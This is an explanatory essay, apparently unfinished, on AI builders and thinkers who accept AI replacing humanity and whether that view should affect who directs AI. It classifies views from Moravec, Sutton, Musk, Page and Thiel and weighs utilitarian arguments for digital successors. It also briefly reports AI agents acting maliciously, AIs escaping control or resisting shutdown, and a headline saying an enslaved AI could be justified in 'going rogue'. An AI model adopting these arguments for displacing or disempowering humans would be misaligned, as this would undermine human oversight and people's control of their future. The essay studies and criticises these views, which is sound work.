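# AI developers who accept human replacement, and whether their views should affect who directs AI

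## The dispute and what a reader needs to know first

Some people who build or fund advanced artificial intelligence have said they would accept, or even welcome, a future in which AI replaces humanity. The dispute is over whether holding that view is a reason for someone else to decide how a superintelligent system is built. People previously argued about this in private and at specialist conferences, but since 2025 it has also been discussed in the press and, briefly, in a federal courtroom.

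The human-replacement view is the belief that it would be acceptable or good for AI or other successors to take humanity's place, even if humans ceased to exist. Successionism is the version of this view in which AI is humanity's rightful heir. Directing AI development means deciding what advanced AI to build, how fast, and with what aims.

### Superintelligence, alignment, extinction and disempowerment

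Superintelligence means software that far outperforms humans in almost every kind of thinking. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* gives a similar definition. Nobody has built such a system, but Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced people inside AI companies that one is imminent.

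Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell regards alignment as the central difficulty of advanced AI. Engineers can align a system only after somebody has chosen its aims. Most AI companies say they want those aims to reflect human values. The successionists in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) think that goal is a mistake, because they believe AIs could become morally better than people.

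Extinction means that no humans remain. A promise to reduce "existential risk" is not necessarily a promise to prevent this, because the term doesn't always refer to human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, points out in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that the Future of Humanity Institute, an influential research centre, sometimes distinguished between "x-risk" and "hx-risk". X-risk covered threats to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AIs, while hx-risk covered threats to humans. Under these definitions, a future with thriving AIs and no people is a large hx-risk but almost no x-risk.

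Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Chin and colleagues complain that most writing on the subject never defines control. They propose that people are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can keep control at one level and lose it at another. They might still choose their meals and friends but have no say in how their economy or government runs. Enough disruption could also cost humans their control without a machine taking it. Chin and colleagues summarise three routes to disempowerment from earlier work by Bales: AI systems could exercise power over people directly, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or become the main force that determines humanity's future.

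Either outcome could happen quickly, through an AI that escapes control, or gradually. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) describes both paths, and its writer thinks disempowerment followed by extinction could be more likely than not.

People who work on AI do not treat human disempowerment and extinction as equal. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI to rule humanity permanently, and benevolently if all went well. He did not prefer this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. He was resigned to disempowerment, so it would be a mistake to count him as a successionist.

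Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey asked about the two outcomes together. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has given a figure of 10 to 20 per cent, but has also said that anyone who gives such figures is guessing wildly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports Hinton's remarks alongside the finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously without human direction.

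### Why a few people's views could matter

Few companies can build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and few people in each company make the main decisions. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, said in a podcast conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that so few people have the necessary technical ability that their personal beliefs influence decisions that could affect a whole civilisation. *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, a TIME opinion piece (Bucar, 2026), adds that these beliefs influence decisions in private, where outsiders cannot examine them.

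A belief about replacement could change a decision without any ill will. Suppose a chief executive estimates that a planned system has a 10 per cent chance of ending the human race, and that in eight out of ten such cases a flourishing civilisation of AIs would carry on. An executive who wants humans to survive counts the full 10 per cent as disaster. One who accepts replacement counts only the 2 per cent in which nothing of value remains, and so may go ahead where the other would stop.

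The reasoning applies only where an executive has real discretion and acts on the belief. Wanting humans to survive does not guarantee caution either. Some of the researchers in Sun's circle think there is a chance their technology will kill everyone, but they build it anyway. Sun attributes this to optimism, a sense that the technology is coming regardless, or fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". She worries that safety policy becomes harder to advance when some prominent people do not agree that humans should stay in charge, though she does not think most people in the companies are indifferent to human control.

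### Who directs AI development

A founder chooses a company's purpose, its legal form and its first staff. The founder's control weakens as others bring in money and talent. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and gave it at least $38 million. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control, lost a power struggle with Sam Altman and left in 2018.

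The chief executive has the most day-to-day discretion over which systems to train, when to release them, and how much to spend on safety work. There are internal checks, such as the OpenAI safety board that reviews new models before release, but such a body is part of the company whose models it reviews.

The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which is formally the strongest power of all. OpenAI's board used it in November 2023, when it removed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with its members. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, describes the pushback from staff that followed, and Altman is still chief executive. The episode suggests that a board can exercise this power only if the staff go along with it. The board's stated complaint concerned Altman's conduct, not his beliefs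 about humanity.

Investors decide who can afford to build advanced AI. By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to do so, and they began to discuss a for-profit arm. Suppliers of computing power have similar influence. Musk testified that OpenAI had relied on his links to the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia for its computing power, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Investors have less influence over the details of a system, such as how a model behaves when its instructions conflict.

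Senior researchers decide those details. At Anthropic, philosophers help write the "constitution" that the company uses to train the values and behaviour of its Claude models. Researchers with rare skills can also leave for a rival, which gives them leverage that ordinary employees lack. They may not keep that leverage, because Hendrycks expects development to depend less on individual human talent as AI systems automate more of the research. If so, the group that directs AI could become smaller still.

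Governments can restrict who uses frontier systems, though they do not design them. In June 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable and Mythos, after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access. Such interventions have been rare so far, and Sun calls most policy action on AI "extremely limited". The public has less influence than any of the groups above. Sun thinks people protest against data centres because they see no other way to influence AI.

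### The dispute by date

- 2015: By Musk's account under oath, Google's co-founder Larry Page told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist", someone who gives a being's interests more weight because of its species.
- 2022: The physicist Guillaume Verdon started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible and sees growing intelligence as the direction of the universe.
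- September 2025: Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI attended.
- April and May 2026: Musk told the Page story in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May, as Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported.
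- 28 May 2026: Vox published its account of the symposium and brought the word "successionist" to a wide readership.
- 9 September 2026: Hendrycks, whom xAI had taken on as safety adviser in 2023 according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, argued that government should not let beliefs that recommend human extinction guide AI development.
- 25 September 2026: Sibarium (2026), in *'Suicidal Compassion'*, borrowed Hendrycks's phrase for an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon about Anthropic staff who think AI systems may deserve moral consideration, a position that does not amount to wanting AI to replace humans.
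- 6 October 2026: Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objected that the word hides a commoner wish, for machine-enhanced descendants of humans to take over.
- 25 November 2026: Mills reported that Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang opposed handing society's decisions to superintelligent AI, an idea with support among some staff at Anthropic, whose spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control.

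### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about these events tend to slide between a question of fact, a question of morals and a question of authority.

The factual question is what particular people believe, and the evidence is weaker than headlines suggest. Musk's story about Page relies on his memory of a private conversation. He told it in a lawsuit against OpenAI, a competitor, whose lawyer attributed the suit to "sour grapes". Vox could name only the keynote speakers at the symposium, and Sun's contacts spoke off the record. Attending the symposium is also weak evidence that someone accepts human replacement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke there in favour of keeping AI as a tool.

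The next question is whether the human-replacement view is morally wrong. Polls and transcripts cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what makes a future good and on whether humans have a claim to continue even if they are not the best available minds.

The question of authority is whether holding the view should affect who directs AI development. One answer is a belief test, a rule or practice that lets a person's beliefs decide whether they may hold a role. The alternative is a conduct rule, which governs what a person or company does, whatever they believe. People have also proposed keeping AI from certain people or companies for reasons other than belief. Musk, for example, testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from anyone trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as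 AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

Someone can think the human-replacement view is badly wrong and still oppose barring its holders from directing AI. They might believe that freedom of thought covers even repugnant views, that a test would only teach people to hide their opinions, or that strict rules on testing and release make an executive's private philosophy unimportant.

Conversely, someone can consistently think the human-replacement view is correct, or have no opinion on it, and still want other people to direct AI. A pacifist may be right about war, and a country under attack would still have reason to choose a different defence minister. Part of Hendrycks's case has this form. He argues against letting AI be guided by total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever has it. Most of the public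 rejects this theory, he says, so letting it guide such a powerful technology would be undemocratic. That argument, if sound, holds even if the theory is true. It would also count against anyone else who directs AI on principles that the public rejects, which may include many people who have never wished for a successor to humanity.

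## What counts as a human-replacement view

Two people can both predict that AI will take humanity's place, one as a warning and the other as a hope, and headline writers tend to give them the same label. Telling them apart requires asking what each person expects to happen to humans and, separately, what they think of that outcome.

### Five attitudes and three outcomes

A person can take at least five attitudes to replacement, and some people hold more than one at a time:

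- Predicting it: the person expects it to happen, whether or not they would like it to.
- Being resigned to it: the person expects it and dislikes it, but sees no workable way to stop it.
- Finding it acceptable under conditions: the person would be content to see it happen if the successor met some standard, such as being conscious or wiser than people.
- Preferring it: the person thinks it would be better than a future in which humans carry on.
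- Working to bring it about: the person acts in order to make it happen.

The middle three differ in how they would respond to a hypothetical treaty. Suppose it could reliably stop AI from ever replacing humans, and people would still get the medicines and wealth that AI can provide. A resigned person would sign straight away. Someone who accepts replacement under conditions would first ask what kind of successor the treaty would prevent, and someone who prefers replacement would refuse. We can't tell from a prediction alone what the person who made it would do.

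The last attitude, working to bring replacement about, depends on a person's purpose. An engineer may speed up the arrival of a system that replaces humans while hoping that it won't. If that counted, almost everyone at a frontier AI company might qualify, and the category would be too broad to be useful.

Human replacement can mean extinction, disempowerment, or humans changing into something else. The third outcome covers merging brains with computers and "uploading", which means copying the structure of a brain into software in the hope that the person goes on living there. This change doesn't require anyone to lose power, because people alive today might become the successors themselves.

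The human-replacement view covers only part of this grid, because it requires accepting, at least conditionally, a future with no humans. Someone who would let AI rule, provided that people survive and prosper, accepts only disempowerment. Whether someone who wants humans to change holds the view depends on what they would accept happening to people who prefer to stay as they are.

### Machines as descendants

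The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view an influential early form in a paper for a 1987 workshop on artificial life, published in the proceedings in 1989. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, quotes him as saying, "This is the end." Moravec expected machines to grow from simple devices into beings so far above us that we could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". He also expected human minds to move into code, so his forecast combines the end of the biological species with the survival of some people as software. In a later book, *Robot* (1999), he expressed a preference as a parent might, advising humans to "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

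Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award in computing for his work on reinforcement learning (training software by reward), used similar language in 2023. Announcing a talk called *AI Succession*, he wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He was both predicting succession and accepting it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he broadened the claim to say that the successors might be AIs or augmented humans. He also said that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Sutton is therefore committed to the view that humans will lose their leading position, but not to a view on whether any humans will remain afterwards.

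Everything known about Larry Page's view comes from other people. Musk testified that the argument in which Page called him a "speciesist" gave him the idea of OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard Page and Musk have an argument of this kind at a party, where Page defended digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark is not neutral, since he campaigns on the dangers of AI and Musk has funded his institute, but he published his account years before the lawsuit. His account supports the claim that Page welcomed digital successors, but the stronger claim that Page thought human extinction would be fine rests on Musk's word alone.

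### Indifference to biology, and "worthy" successors

Guillaume Verdon and a co-author, both writing under pseudonyms, set out the principles of e/acc in July 2022. They said the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning that it does not matter to them whether minds run on cells or on chips. This is indifference rather than a preference for machines. A person with no allegiance to biology would not mind whether humans vanished or stayed, as long as intelligence kept growing. On the grid, this counts as acceptance on the single condition that intelligence continues. On a later question-and-answer page, supporters of the movement denied wanting to get rid of humans and listed human flourishing among their values. They can be sincere about this and still accept replacement, because someone can be fond of humans without thinking that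 the future must contain them.

Someone can want AI quickly without holding a human-replacement view. The investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, but Wright describes the destiny in the manifesto as humanity's own, with people as masters and civilisers of the cosmos. An accelerationist of this kind wants humans in charge and thinks the danger is exaggerated.

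Daniel Faggella goes further than Verdon in explicitly preferring that AI determine the future, but less far in making that preference conditional on the AI being worthy. In June 2025, before the New York symposium, he held a gathering in San Francisco whose invitation said that the proper aim of advanced AI was to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He organises events to persuade AI researchers of this view, so he is also working to bring the outcome about, at least by argument. Faggella thinks that a careless race would probably produce an unworthy successor, and he has called for international governance to prevent that. Because he wants the successor to decide the future in humanity's place, his view is a wish for human disempowerment. It does not require that humans die, though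 it includes no protection for them once the successor has taken over.

### Peter Thiel's pause

In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, one of Silicon Valley's most powerful investors, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, and the clip spread widely. Novak (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* that the pause, the "I don't know" and the stammering "said it all".

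Novak leaves out what came next. Douthat pressed Thiel on whether the human race should survive, and Thiel answered "Yes". He went on to talk about transhumanism and Christianity. Wright finds this part incoherent, but reports that Thiel wants people to be free to alter their hearts, minds and entire bodies. Together, these answers put Thiel in the third column, because he wants humans to become something much more capable and longer-lived, and he said when asked directly that they should survive. He may have hesitated because he had to think about whether a transformed humanity would still count as the human race, or because he doubted whether survival matters. A few seconds of silence isn't enough to tell which, and anyone who cites the pause without the "Yes" misreports the exchange.

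### Elon Musk's bootloader

Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, a small program that runs when a computer is switched on and prepares the machine for its main software. He has made the comparison for more than a decade, and his tone has changed over that time.

According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Elon Musk's worry about AI goes back to a 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk explained that colonies on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there, and Musk had no answer. On 3 August 2014, Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable". He repeated the thought on 2 April 2025 without the hope or the regret, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity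 is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". Arena Magazine interprets the 2025 version as resignation mixed with some awe.

In the post that caused the trouble, on the night of 4 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was replying to a user who had remarked that Musk was already calling the technology "SI" in 2014.

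Critics took this as approval of replacement. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that Musk's "endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, asked Andreessen and others whether they agreed with Musk that humanity had been a bootloader for a "successor species". Novak went furthest, concluding that Musk has no allegiance to humanity as a species, partly because he speaks of extending "the light of consciousness" without using the word "humanity". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was milder, describing Musk as recasting his old warning while still having concerns about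 safety.

Musk's longer remarks from the same year fit neither the harshest reading nor a reassuring one. Speaking to Patel early in 2026, he called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted to ensure that "humans are along for the ride". In the same answer he said it was hard to imagine humans being in charge once they have perhaps 1 per cent of all intelligence. He thought people could instead give AI values that lead it to spread intelligence through the universe.

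He returned to the subject in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October, about two weeks after the post. According to 虎嗅网's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that AI still threatens human existence and that no individual can halt the race to build it, so he had chosen to take part and try to steer. He considers permanent human control unworkable as engineering. He expects a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without actively ruling them. As a safeguard, he proposes training AI to seek truth and be curious, so that it finds human civilisation worth keeping.

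Musk predicts disempowerment and has stopped objecting to it, but he says he wants humans to survive. His October post can be read in two ways. He may think that humanity succeeds by launching superintelligence, whether or not any humans remain. Or he may think that humanity is a bootloader whether it likes it or not, and that the best result still available is for its creation to go far. The first is a human-replacement view, and the second is closer to finding consolation in an outcome he is resigned to. The metaphor fits both readings. As Arena Magazine points out, a bootloader is not necessarily deleted once it has done its job, although it no longer runs anything. Marcus and Miller are right that something has changed since 2014, when Musk hoped the comparison was false.

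Here is where the statements fall, with each person placed by his own words unless the entry says otherwise.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Humans change into something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts it | | Musk (2014, as a worry; 2025), Sutton | Sutton (2025) |
| Is resigned to it | | Musk (October 2026, on the milder reading) | |
| Accepts it under conditions | Verdon; Musk (October 2026, as critics read him) | Sutton | |
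| Prefers it | Moravec; Page (by Musk's account only) | Faggella, if the successor is worthy | Moravec, Thiel |
| Works to bring it about | | Faggella, by argument | |

The bottom left cell is empty. None of these men has said he is trying to end the human race, and most of the disagreement about them is over what they would tolerate.

### Is caring about AI a replacement view?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, argued in his May 2025 essay *The stakes of AI moral status* that "near-term AIs might well be conscious". If they are, he wrote, the default plan is to treat conscious beings "like property", with no pay and no rights. "I'm not saying AI is slavery," he added, but he asked readers to imagine a world where people are about to invent slavery, notice in time and decide against it.

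The Washington Free Beacon centred its September 2026 article on this essay. According to the headline, company officials thought an enslaved AI could be "justified in going rogue". Sibarium noted the irony that Carlsmith, whom Anthropic had hired to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, was worrying about what humans might do to AI. The article also quoted Dario Amodei saying that AI systems "may be deserving of important rights".

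Carlsmith's argument concerns what people may do to an AI, whereas the human-replacement view concerns whether an AI may take our place. A person can hold strong opinions on the first question and reject replacement outright, just as opponents of factory farming object to how cattle are treated without wanting cattle to replace people. Carlsmith's other work also suggests that he rejects replacement. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he treats the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI as a catastrophe to be prevented.

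The claim in the headline is harder to dismiss. Someone who believes that a mistreated AI could be justified in rebelling might also have to accept the result if the rebellion succeeded. But the same belief is a reason not to mistreat AIs, which is the lesson Carlsmith draws from his comparison with slavery. Giving AIs the vote could lead to replacement, because software is easy to copy, and if every copy of a conscious AI had a vote, humans would soon be outvoted. Supporters of AI rights would be accepting disempowerment if they foresaw this and still wanted AIs to vote, but not if they only wanted AIs protected from cruelty.

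Support for a particular protection for AI models is little evidence that someone accepts human replacement. In October 2026, Musk and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, both backed Anthropic's rule against users repeatedly acting cruelly towards its models. Levie doubts that language models are conscious, but he supported the rule because future models may learn from the way people treat present ones. Musk wrote that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". As Novak noticed, their reasons were unrelated, and neither implies that machines should replace anyone.

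### Uploaders, the resigned, and those who would hand over the keys

Transhumanists who want to upload their minds are difficult to place because wanting to become software doesn't imply a view about what should happen to anybody else. Sam Altman has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company, Nectome, to have his brain digitised after death, as Torres recounts. This is a plan for his own survival, and would become a human-replacement view if he also thought that everyone should make the change, or that it would be fine for those who declined to die out. But whatever Altman wants, if an upload is only a copy and the original person is dead, a world of uploads would have no humans in it, even though everybody involved had meant to survive.

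The engineer Teslo met is an easier case. He expects a benevolent AI to rule permanently but would rather it did not, and he would sign the treaty. Somebody watching only his work could not tell him from an enthusiast, though, because both build the same system.

Some people fall between these two, in that they would deliberately hand power to AI and expect humans to benefit. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in an October 2026 open letter that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He prefers to give scientists the time they need to solve alignment first. He supports Plan A, which, according to Torres, who opposes it, ends with people willingly giving all power to trustworthy AIs. One reader, Will Solfiac, was shocked by how many AI safety people "prefer human disempowerment (via AI utopia)". Torres counts Alexander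 among those who favour extinction.

Solfiac's description of the plan is fair if Torres has summarised it correctly, but on this evidence Torres's own description is not. Many people would hate a future in which AIs rule and humans flourish, but its supporters have not said that the humans in it are dispensable.

### When "anti-human" fits

"Anti-human" can describe a motive or a result. As a motive, it fits someone who thinks people are a blight and would be glad to see them gone. Hardly anyone on the grid talks this way. Moravec wanted to be proud of his robots, and Sutton invites people to think of AIs as offspring. They would accept humanity's end for the sake of something they admire more.

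The word fits better as a description of the result. A person who would let humanity end so that better minds could take over has accepted the worst thing that can happen to humans, even if he speaks warmly of them. The word therefore applies to Moravec, and to Page if Musk's account is accurate. It does not apply to Carlsmith or the resigned engineer, who both want humans to keep their place, and it would be a strange word for Thiel after his "Yes". Calling people who want humans to survive "speciesist", as Page reportedly called Musk, has the same fault, since it judges them before anyone has heard their reasons.

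### What "successionist" leaves out

Torres considers the other popular label, "successionist", too narrow. Vox's definition, with AI as the "rightful heir", covers people who would build new minds from scratch and let them displace us, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island. It leaves out a group that Torres believes is far larger, which wants our successors to be transformed versions of ourselves. Many in this group strongly object to AI successionism, and want an aligned superintelligence so that they can merge with it. A reader who knows only the word "successionist" may therefore count them among the defenders of humanity.

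Torres splits the larger group's programme into two steps. The first is to create or become a posthuman species, and the second is to replace humanity with it. People who want only the first hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view", and people who want both hold the "replacement view". Torres argues that the distinction will not last in practice, because posthumans would run everything and ordinary humans would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes, so our species would soon die out.

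The point about the label is correct, and it is a good reason to prefer the term "human-replacement view", which covers AI and other successors alike. Torres's examples are less convincing. Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist" because Altman wants to merge with machines, and includes Amodei because he wrote that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", in a passage that also said the technology carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out. The case against Amodei therefore depends on Torres's forecast of what posthumans would do, which Amodei may not share. Someone who wrongly believes that humans and posthumans can live side by side is mistaken about the future but has not endorsed extinction.

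The distinction between the two kinds of successor is also less clear than Torres's argument requires. The economist Robin Hanson has written that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and he includes AIs built from scratch rather than from uploaded human minds.

### Is transhumanism antihumanism?

The poet and critic Adam Kirsch reaches a conclusion like Torres's by a different argument. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), he groups transhumanists with "Anthropocene antihumanists", who think humans damage nature so much that the planet would be better with few of them or none. Kirsch says the two movements dislike each other's aims but both look forward to a world without us.

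The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) rejects the pairing of transhumanism with antihumanism. In *The penalty of Adams*, he argues that Kirsch has misunderstood evolution, because new forms of life can arise without the old ones disappearing. Simple cells without a nucleus found more places to live after complex cells evolved, and lizards and birds did not vanish when mammals spread. He complains that many transhumanists make the same error, so that people hear "AI is the next step in evolution" as "AI will exterminate us". He says most living transhumanists see the extinction of ordinary humans as neither unavoidable nor desirable. He places transhumanism much closer to ordinary humanism than either is to antihumanism, because transhumanists want to add to what humans are, while antihumanists want an ending after which nobody can choose anything.

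Ćirković's argument is a good answer to Kirsch's claim that the two movements want the same thing, but it is weaker as reassurance about safety. His examples are huge groups of organisms, and a group can thrive while many of its members die out. Humanity is a single species. Its nearest relatives, the Neanderthals, disappeared after modern humans moved into their territory, and so did many of the world's large mammals. Ćirković also offers no survey to support his claim about what most transhumanists think, and he defines transhumanism as any view that people can rationally improve the human condition through knowledge, which includes many people who have never thought about posthumans.

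Ćirković's second defence concedes more. He writes that a future with nobody in human form could still have human values. In his view, "disappear" should mean vanishing without trace, so a humanity that turned into something better would not have disappeared. But a person who is content with a future of posthumans and no humans, because the posthumans kept our values, has accepted replacement. Whether that is troubling depends largely on how it came about. If every human chose to change, over many generations, nobody would have lost anything they wanted to keep, but if some refused and the others let them die out, the loss would be as complete as the one in Moravec's forecast.

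The underlying disagreement between Torres and Ćirković is whether posthumans would leave room for a planet of ordinary people. Neither forecast shows what a particular transhumanist would want if there weren't room for both. Finding out requires asking that person, as Douthat asked Thiel, and reporting the full answer.

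## The reasons given for replacement, and the replies

If the human-replacement view is plainly monstrous, its opponents can exclude its holders from AI without much argument, just as a children's home can reject an applicant who approves of cruelty to children. But excluding them needs more justification if thoughtful people can reach the view by steps that others find plausible. Opponents might then cite reasons such as the size of the stakes or the fact that nobody else agreed to the outcome.

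Supporters of replacement mostly argue that AIs could have better lives than people, that greater intelligence should prevail, or that AIs are our children. How much these arguments could justify depends partly on how humanity would end.

### Killing people and dying out

Humanity could end because something kills everyone, or because people have fewer and fewer children until nobody is left. Torres, writing in 2025 about extinction by superintelligence, calls the process "Going Extinct" and the state that follows it "Being Extinct". Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. Torres sorts views about the rest into three families:

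- Equivalence views: extinction is only as bad as the process. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a qualified version of this.
- Further-loss views: the state is bad too, because it rules out future happiness, art, science and projects that take many generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that losing the last 1 per cent of humanity would matter far more than losing the first 99.
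- Pro-extinctionist views: the state would be better than carrying on, usually because life contains so much suffering. Most people who think this still oppose killing anyone.

Torres mainly considers a superintelligence whose existence has no moral value. The assessment changes if the successors have good lives. Total utilitarians normally hold a further-loss view, and one of them, Henry Sidgwick, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But if digital minds would be happier than the humans who would otherwise have existed, total utilitarians would see no overall loss. Their theory can therefore treat extinction as the worst of disasters and still recommend replacement. Equivalence theorists would not object to a gentle end, but their view gives them no reason to want one. Pessimists who want humanity to end because life is suffering have little in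 common with successionists, who would fill the planet with new minds that might also suffer.

People can accept replacement without supporting violence. Chin and colleagues note that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a digital species taking humanity's place.

### The argument from wellbeing

This argument rests on the total utilitarian claim that more wellbeing is better, whoever has it. Robert Nozick attacked that claim in 1974 by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Total utilitarianism seems to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw", and Nozick took this as a reason to reject the theory. Parfit observed that it is hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but easy to imagine a population millions of times larger, which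 would have the same effect on the total.

*Eigenism* (2026) supports the objection with an example in which utilitarians must trade human civilisation for a "sprawling, barely happy AI population". Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion AIs with a wellbeing of 1 each would have twice that total, though their lives would barely be worth living. Most people would not make the trade. However, the example counts only against judging outcomes by total wellbeing, regardless of population size. Someone who wanted to replace humanity with a smaller number of very happy AIs could agree with the objection.

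The next premise is that digital minds would get more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) makes the fullest case for it. The paper uses the term "super-beneficiaries" for such minds because "utility monster" is potentially offensive. Software is quick to copy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A fast enough mind might also live through thousands of years in one calendar year.

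Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, it is even easier to provide, because engineers could build a mind whose main wish is already met, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

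*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this argument doesn't distinguish between two ways the interests of digital minds might outweigh those of humans. One mind might benefit more than any human could, or many ordinary minds might outweigh humans by their number. Many people would give scarce medicine to the patient who would benefit most, but deny that enough small benefits to strangers could justify letting somebody die. They could accept that a mind with more to gain has a stronger claim than a human without accepting that a large number of ordinary minds does.

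The argument also depends on there being a reason to create these minds. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", so nobody is wronged if a blissful mind never exists. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. They find it more plausible to give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

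Narveson's objection no longer applies once the digital minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom write that a simple utilitarian should then give these minds everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful", though they are describing what the theory implies and not recommending it. The same reasoning extends to killing people. A total utilitarian would count the fear, pain and lost years as additional harms, but a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh them.

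### What 0.01 per cent would buy

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide future resources: everything to humans, everything to digital super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find it over 90 per cent as good as owning everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. If total resources grew a millionfold, a 0.01 per cent share would still be a hundred times what humanity has today.

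The 90 per cent figure depends on how quickly people run out of uses for extra wealth. Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth added the same amount to human wellbeing, and total resources grew a trillionfold. Humans who kept everything would gain twelve of these increments, while humans with 0.01 per cent would gain eight, or two-thirds as much. Reaching 90 per cent would take forty tenfold increases in total resources. Shulman and Bostrom's figure therefore requires human wellbeing to level off faster than this, as it may well do. Even if it doesn't, humans with 0.01 per cent would be much richer than people are now.

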